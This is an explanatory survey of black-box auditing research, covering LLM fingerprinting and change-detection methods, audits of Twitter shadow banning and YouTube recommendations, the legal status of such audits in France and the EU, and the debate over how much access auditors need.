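A language model often returns different text each time, so the tester has to find something in it to compare. One solution is to ask yes/no questions, as Richardeau, Le Merrer and others did with 22 models in *The 20 questions game to distinguish large language models* (2024). Four yes/no answers have only 16 possible patterns and five have 32, so telling 22 models apart takes at least five questions. Five would be enough only if the questions split the models almost evenly each time, and real questions seldom do.

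A more structured answer can reveal more about which model gave it. In *LLMs hallucinate graphs too* (2024), Le Merrer and Trédan asked models to reproduce well-known graphs and studied the errors. Their Graph Atlas Distance is the average number of edits needed to correct a model's answers for several small graphs from a standard atlas. Suppose the right answer is a path through four nodes, with links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and the model adds a link 4–1. Removing that link corrects the graph, so its distance is 1. Another model might leave out 2–3 instead and also have a distance of 1, so the graphs themselves identify a model better than the average does.

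Both methods try to identify the model, but a regulator also needs to know how the provider has set it up. The same weights can behave differently with another system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or temperature (how randomly the model picks its words). Fingerprints for detecting stolen models are designed to be unaffected by such differences. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) showed that LLMmap, a leading fingerprint, usually mistook models whose safety training had been removed for the safe originals.

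FLIPS prompts a model to write a random sequence using two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at producing random sequences. In most steps, the model gave one word more than twice the probability of the other, so its bias mattered more than chance. These biases vary with the weights, the prompt and the temperature. FLIPS converts each sequence into zeros and ones and computes 57 statistics, 31 of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators. A classifier trained on 300 sequences per configuration then picks the most likely configuration.

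The researchers tested FLIPS on 237 configurations of 25 open models. With 32 queries, it identified the right configuration 77% of the time, while LLMmap, retrained for the task, never exceeded 33%. FLIPS almost never confused two different models. Most of its errors were between versions of the same model with different system prompts or differently rounded weights. It detected a prompt that made models more harmful 86% of the time, but detected prompts that gave them a conservative or liberal persona only 57% and 55% of the time.

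These figures assume that the configuration is already in the regulator's database. A provider that rewrites its system prompt after an audit will usually create a configuration that isn't there. When about 10% of the test cases came from unknown configurations, FLIPS flagged 41% of those cases, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 checks, it would raise about 40 true alarms and 130 false ones, and miss 56 changes. FLIPS does better than random flagging, but is too unreliable to act on without another test.

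Richardeau and colleagues also assume an honest provider. They compare the fingerprint to a licence plate, which is useful even though criminals can forge one. If a provider sent these odd requests to a proper random number generator, the sequences would be suspiciously good. But if it sent them to the model that passed the audit and used another model to serve customers, FLIPS would not detect the substitution.

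### Watching a service for changes

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has changed can compare the service with its own past, without a database. This is useful even when nobody is cheating. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went unnoticed for weeks.

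Their method, B3IT, applies the idea of a decision boundary to a language model's first token, the word or piece of a word with which its answer begins. The model gives each possible token *i* a score *zᵢ* and picks it with probability

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that two tokens are tied for the top score, and a tiny change to the model raises one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take more than 100,000 queries to notice reliably. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few queries are enough. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt becomes ever more sensitive to almost any small change in the weights, whereas a prompt with a single top token becomes useless.

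Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small irregularities in how servers run the models make them common. To find them, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get different answers. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference. A later check sends five of the prompts three times each and measures how much the answers differ from the reference. The check needs several prompts because an unchanged model with a two-way tie will give three identical answers a quarter of the time.

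B3IT scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on nine open models that the researchers had slightly retrained, pruned or altered with noise. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. MET, the best earlier method with the same access, compares longer samples of text and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The researchers also checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The reseller Together AI had publicly announced one of them, in which it replaced a Mistral model with a different one. The others weren't directly confirmed, so the trial doesn't show how often B3IT raises false alarms. Even a correct alarm may have a harmless cause, such as new hardware. An alarm is therefore a reason for an auditor to repeat the audit, rather than evidence that the provider treats anyone differently.

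B3IT also can't catch a reseller that has supplied the wrong model from the start, because nothing changes. Other tests compare the service with the model it is supposed to run. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) describes a classifier that often separated models of different sizes almost perfectly, which could expose a reseller that passes off a small model as a large one. Token-DiFR compares the service's output with that of a trusted copy run with the same random seed. These tests need a genuine model for comparison, which is easy to get when its weights are public and much harder when the only source is the company under suspicion.

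Chauvin and colleagues found usable ties on 78% of the 131 services they tested. All 131 were fairly cheap, so coverage of the most expensive models is unknown. Models that reason before they answer are harder to check. B3IT can use the first word of the reasoning instead of the answer, but some of these services then charge for extra reasoning with every query. The method did not work on two services where the provider hid the reasoning.

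## Audits of Twitter and YouTube, and the access that auditors need

Le Merrer has also audited two large platforms without their help. The first was Twitter, which users suspected of shadow banning, or making their profiles or posts harder to find without telling them. In July 2018 Twitter denied this in a blog post called "Setting the record straight on shadow banning" and blamed bugs for some of the problems users had noticed. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) tested that explanation in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*.

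### Twitter's bug explanation

The researchers took three tests from shadowban.eu, a website where users could check their own accounts. An account has a suggestion ban if Twitter never suggests it to people who are searching or writing a tweet. It has a search ban if it is missing from the results even when someone searches for its exact name, and a ghost ban if other users see only "This tweet is unavailable" where its tweets should be. The researchers counted an account as banned if it had any of the three bans. Twitter may have had other ways to hide accounts, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

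In April 2020 they checked more than 2.5 million profiles from 86 machines. They started from four groups: random accounts, celebrities, French members of parliament, and accounts that a bot-tracking site listed as "trollbots". For each starting account, they collected up to 33 users it had recently interacted with, then did the same for each of those users. The share of banned accounts was 2.34% in the neighbourhoods of the random accounts, 1.97% around the bots, 0.74% around the celebrities and 0.50% around the members of parliament. The share across all four groups was about 1.5%, so the 2.34% that Le Merrer quotes in his talks applies only to the random group. Even that group left out accounts created after late 2015, because Twitter's newer ID numbers were too sparse to guess.

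If a bug strikes at random, every account has the same 2.34% chance of a ban, whatever happens to the others. The probability of *k* banned accounts in a neighbourhood of *n* is then

C(*n*, *k*) × 0.0234ᵏ × 0.9766ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

One neighbourhood had 703 accounts. A random bug would have hit about 16 of them, but about 319 (45.4%) were affected. The probability of a random bug hitting that many is around 10⁻³¹⁵. This neighbourhood was the most extreme of 947, but the probability is so small that choosing the most extreme case makes no practical difference.

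The result rules out a bug that affects each account independently, but other bugs could also produce clusters. For example, a faulty spam filter could affect everyone who retweets the same few accounts.

As an alternative, the researchers borrowed a simple model of an epidemic. Each account starts out banned with probability *p*₀, and each of these accounts then passes the ban to each neighbour with probability *β*. If accounts have *k* neighbours, the share that ends up banned is roughly

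1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₀*β*)ᵏ.

Many pairs of *p*₀ and *β* give the right overall share of banned accounts. The researchers chose between them using the chance that a neighbour of a banned account was also banned, which was 9.3%, about four times the average. The best fit was *p*₀ = 1.5% and *β* = 9.55%. With the average of about 5.5 neighbours, the formula then gives an overall share of 2.3%, close to what they observed. Neighbourhoods classed as unlikely were 5.35 times as common under the random-bug model as under the epidemic model. This is weaker evidence for the epidemic model than it seems, because the researchers had fitted that model to the clustering, while the bug model could not produce any.

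The good fit also doesn't mean that bans are contagious, because people who talk to each other often behave alike, and a filter that reacts to behaviour would hit them together. Another of the study's results fits this explanation. A classifier given only 18 public features of a profile, such as its numbers of tweets and likes, could tell banned accounts from others with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers did not analyse the tweets' content, so their data can't show whether Twitter was targeting opinions or spam, or whether anyone at the company intended the pattern.

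Even so, Le Merrer says the study led Twitter to withdraw its 2018 post, drew newspaper coverage and prompted a question in the European Parliament.

### Rabbit holes on YouTube

A recommender is harder to test than a ban, because every user sees something different. Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023), in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, looked for a way to detect "rabbit holes" without labelling videos by hand. In a rabbit hole, a user gets more and more of one kind of video.

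They began with a deliberately simple model, in which a catalogue has 900 general videos and 100 children's videos. The recommender remembers the last ten videos that a user watched, and if four of them were for children, each new recommendation is a children's video with probability 4/10. The user always watches one of the recommended videos, picked at random. Sooner or later the last ten videos are all of one kind, and from then on the user never sees the other kind. On average, a tenth of users end up seeing only children's videos, which is the same as those videos' share of the catalogue, so the recommender doesn't favour them.

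Users in the same rabbit hole get similar recommendations. Suppose a platform has 100 children's videos and 900 general ones, and recommends 50 to each user. Two users who see only children's videos will have about half their lists in common (50/100), while two who see only general videos will share about 6% (50/900). An outsider can therefore look for rabbit holes by comparing lists, without knowing what the videos are about.

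To get such lists from YouTube, the researchers ran bots that watched each video for about five minutes. They collected 16.4 million recommendations between 18 February and 22 March 2022. They first checked that YouTube personalised its recommendations for bots. Videos have the same ID on YouTube and YouTube Kids, so the researchers could measure what share of the recommended videos were also on YouTube Kids. When bots watched children's channels, that share rose from 6% to nearly 60%, with most of the rise occurring within three videos.

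In the main experiment, 5,438 bots each watched a video from one of 25 channels, then four more chosen by autoplay. The channels were children's channels, mainstream media channels, and right-wing channels that an earlier study had labelled "intellectual dark web", "alt-light" or "alt-right". The researchers used an algorithm to sort the results into three clusters based only on the recommendations. The clusters largely matched the three types of channel, scoring 0.88 on the Rand index, which is the share of pairs that two groupings either both put together or both keep apart.

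They also measured how fast a video draws a user away from the mainstream, which they defined as the average recommendations for a brand-new user. Nearly all the bots that started with a children's video left the mainstream at once. Of those that started with a video from the alt-right channel The Golden One, only about 45% had left after two videos, a smaller share than of those that started with a random video from the home page. The researchers suggested that YouTube might avoid following extreme videos with similar ones.

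This measures how strongly YouTube reacts to a video, not whether the reaction is harmful. Most parents would want one children's video to lead to another. The study's two measures also disagree. Lists were more similar among bots that started on right-wing channels than among bots that started on children's channels, so under the model the right-wing channels form the tighter rabbit hole. Some of that similarity may come from bots that never left the mainstream. The bots also accepted every video that autoplay offered, which real viewers don't.

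The homepage of Le Merrer also lists a project that monitored YouTube during the 2022 elections in France.

### Audits as evidence in France

YouTube's terms of service forbid most automated access, so researchers who run bots there take a legal risk. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) distinguished two forms of audit, examined such risks under French law, and asked whether a court would accept an audit's results.

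A "Bobby" audit, named after the British policeman on the beat, checks a fixed rule. If a travel site claims to list flights by price, the auditor looks for an expensive flight above a cheaper one, and a single example proves the claim false. But if 300 random searches turn up no violation, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of searches contain one.

A "Sherlock" audit investigates without a fixed rule to test. If the site's only stated criterion for ranking flights is relevance, the auditor collects many rankings, builds a model that imitates them and studies the model. The Twitter study had elements of both forms, since checking whether an account appears in search is a Bobby audit and explaining the pattern of bans is a Sherlock audit.

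The simpler form is often riskier for the auditor, because it tends to use existing data. Someone who sends real people's CVs to a hiring system is processing personal data and must comply with the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of revenue. Under French criminal law, collecting such data unfairly can also lead to five years in prison. A French civil court may refuse unlawfully obtained evidence, but it can accept it if the claimant had no other way to prove the case and the intrusion was proportionate. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, endorsed this balancing test in December 2023. A Bobby result that a court accepts should carry as much weight as evidence found by hand, since anyone can repeat the query.

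Sherlock audits can use invented inputs, which avoids most of the privacy problems. But their conclusions depend on the auditor's model of the system, and as of 2022 no court had decided how much weight to give such an audit. Le Merrer and his co-authors expected these audits to be used mostly for whistleblowing. That is risky for auditors, because the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects only people who learned of a violation through their work, which excludes most outside researchers.

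### What EU law allows in late 2026

Two EU laws that were still proposals when the law paper appeared have since passed. The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year, and it lets the European Commission demand access to their data and algorithms. Researchers who study risks to society can request data that is already public on the platform. Since October 2025, those vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

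The AI Act, in force since August 2024, mainly gives access to authorities. They can obtain documentation and training data for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and source code if other checks prove insufficient. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The Commission's own powers to demand access to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and to evaluate them apply from August 2026.

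Neither law gives a refused borrower or an independent researcher the right to query a bank's model. The AI Act entitles people to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but the bouncer problem applies to those explanations too.

### Comparing the official interface with public pages

Auditors who do get access often get it through an official interface that the provider runs. The provider could connect this interface to a fairer model than the one its users encounter. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, proposed checking the interface's answers against a second source, such as the public pages. They point to the 2024 European elections, when researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official interface and its public one. Ordinary faults can also cause such discrepancies, so finding one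 doesn't prove deception.

The two sources rarely match perfectly. A hiring system's official interface might have a field for gender, while the public form takes only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from first names, and a rule based mainly on the last letter was right 94.2% of the time for French names. If the provider is honest, wrong guesses alone would cause about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and there would be more than 12 mismatches less than 5% of the time. The auditor has to estimate the error rate from an independent source, such as a census, because a provider that could influence the estimate could pass off its lies as wrong guesses.

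In a simulation, the researchers used an income predictor that gave women favourable answers at 24% of the rate for men. To raise this ratio above 80%, a common legal threshold, the provider reversed 32% of women's unfavourable answers in the audit. The paper reports that the researchers detected the reversals 70% of the time with 127 comparisons, out of a budget of 750 queries, and every time with about 340.

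The paper offers regulators formulas for planning audits, but the formulas need correcting first. The formula for how many answers a cheating provider must change gives a negative number at the 80% threshold. The formula for the chance of detection gives nearly 100% for the case with 127 comparisons, rather than 70%. A less unfair provider would also be harder to catch. For example, the lender that approves 60% of men and 45% of women could reach the threshold by reversing only about 5% of its refusals of women, which would raise their approval rate to 48%. The method also fails if the provider recognises the auditor on its public pages as well.

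### One delivery of data instead of queries

In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) studied a different problem, that an auditor may not know what the provider's users are like. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The true gap between men and women was one percentage point, but auditors who tested the model on people from another state misestimated it by 13 points on average.

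In P2NIA, the provider runs its model on its own records and sends the auditor a single protected copy of the records and decisions, so the auditor sends no queries. The provider can protect them by adding random errors. For example, if people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully half the time and otherwise answer by coin toss, a true 30% share of yes answers will appear as 40%, and the auditor can work backwards to the 30% without knowing who answered truthfully. Alternatively, the provider can generate synthetic people whose statistics match those of the real ones.

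On two census datasets, P2NIA's estimates were generally closer to the truth than those of a black-box audit. But that audit was a weak baseline, because it used made-up people whose attributes were each chosen at random. Most of the tests also used weak privacy protection (*ε* = 10), which allows one person's data to change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Stronger protection made the estimates less accurate.

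*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nothing proves the decisions in the file came from the provider's real model, so a dishonest provider can change them. In his slides, Le Merrer describes a trick that would be harder to spot, in which the provider selects genuine records that together look fair. P2NIA is therefore useful for a provider that wants an accurate audit without exposing its customers, but it offers no protection against one that wants to cheat.

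### Auditors who work together

Auditors with few queries can learn more from them by sharing the answers. For example, a lender's decision about a 30-year-old woman helps both an auditor checking for age bias and one checking for gender bias. In simulations in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024), two auditors who shared their answers reduced their average error by 17% to 25%.

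Planning the queries together can increase the error. With *m* yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵐ combinations, and one natural plan is to divide the *B* queries equally among them. A combination that covers a share *p* of the population then adds to the variance of the estimate in proportion to *p*² × 2ᵐ / *B*. Five auditors with 500 queries each would send only about 78 for each of the 32 combinations, even for one that covers a tenth of the population or more. In the simulations, planning had lost most of its advantage by five auditors, and on US census data the error began to rise.

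Dividing the queries equally causes the problem, so auditors who sample at random and share their answers avoid it. Biswas and colleagues add that auditors should pool their raw counts instead of averaging their separate estimates of the gap, because each auditor's sample may have a different mix of groups.

### The dispute over black-box access

In his slides, Le Merrer calls black-box audits "compromised" and describes the capacity of language models as a major problem for such audits. An auditor can still prompt a language model for a yes or no and test it like any other classifier. Godinot and colleagues wrote that they hoped to show that regulators should get more than black-box access.

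Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an algorithm-auditing company, takes the opposite view in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She was responding to a different paper, which argued that black-box access is too limited for rigorous audits because it doesn't reveal how a system works or why it fails. O'Neil replied that an auditor's job is to find out whether a system treats people badly. She said that whoever has to fix the system should find the cause, and that an auditor who also did the repairs would have a conflict of interest.

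This is a good reply to the paper she was criticising, but it doesn't address Le Merrer's worry that a system might give auditors false answers. Besides queries, her audits use all the historical data she can get from cooperative companies or through regulators that insist on it, so she can see how a system treated real people. A provider would have to falsify or withhold records to deceive her, which is riskier than giving an auditor special answers. Le Merrer would probably count such records as the kind of extra information that an auditor needs.

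*AI Auditing and the Access Question*, by Cen and Alur, compares access to a model's training data, its training procedure, its basic design and the finished model. Cen and Alur conclude that querying the finished model is often enough, much as a crash test can show whether a car is safe without taking it apart. Auditors can't tell from the other kinds of access how a model will behave, since the same data and procedure can produce very different models. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or give a person enough information to contest a decision.

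They also wrote that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the AI would behave in practice, unlike the results of auditing human staff, who may act differently when watched. That is true only if the auditor is querying the model that customers use, which Le Merrer doubts. Full access to a model's weights wouldn't remove the doubt, because the provider could hand over one model and run another.

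Cen and Alur's point about the burden of proof may be more useful here. If a regulator presumes that a provider complies with the law until the evidence shows otherwise, the provider gains by revealing as little as possible. Under the reverse presumption, it has to provide enough evidence to pass.

Some AI companies have begun to offer deeper access voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).
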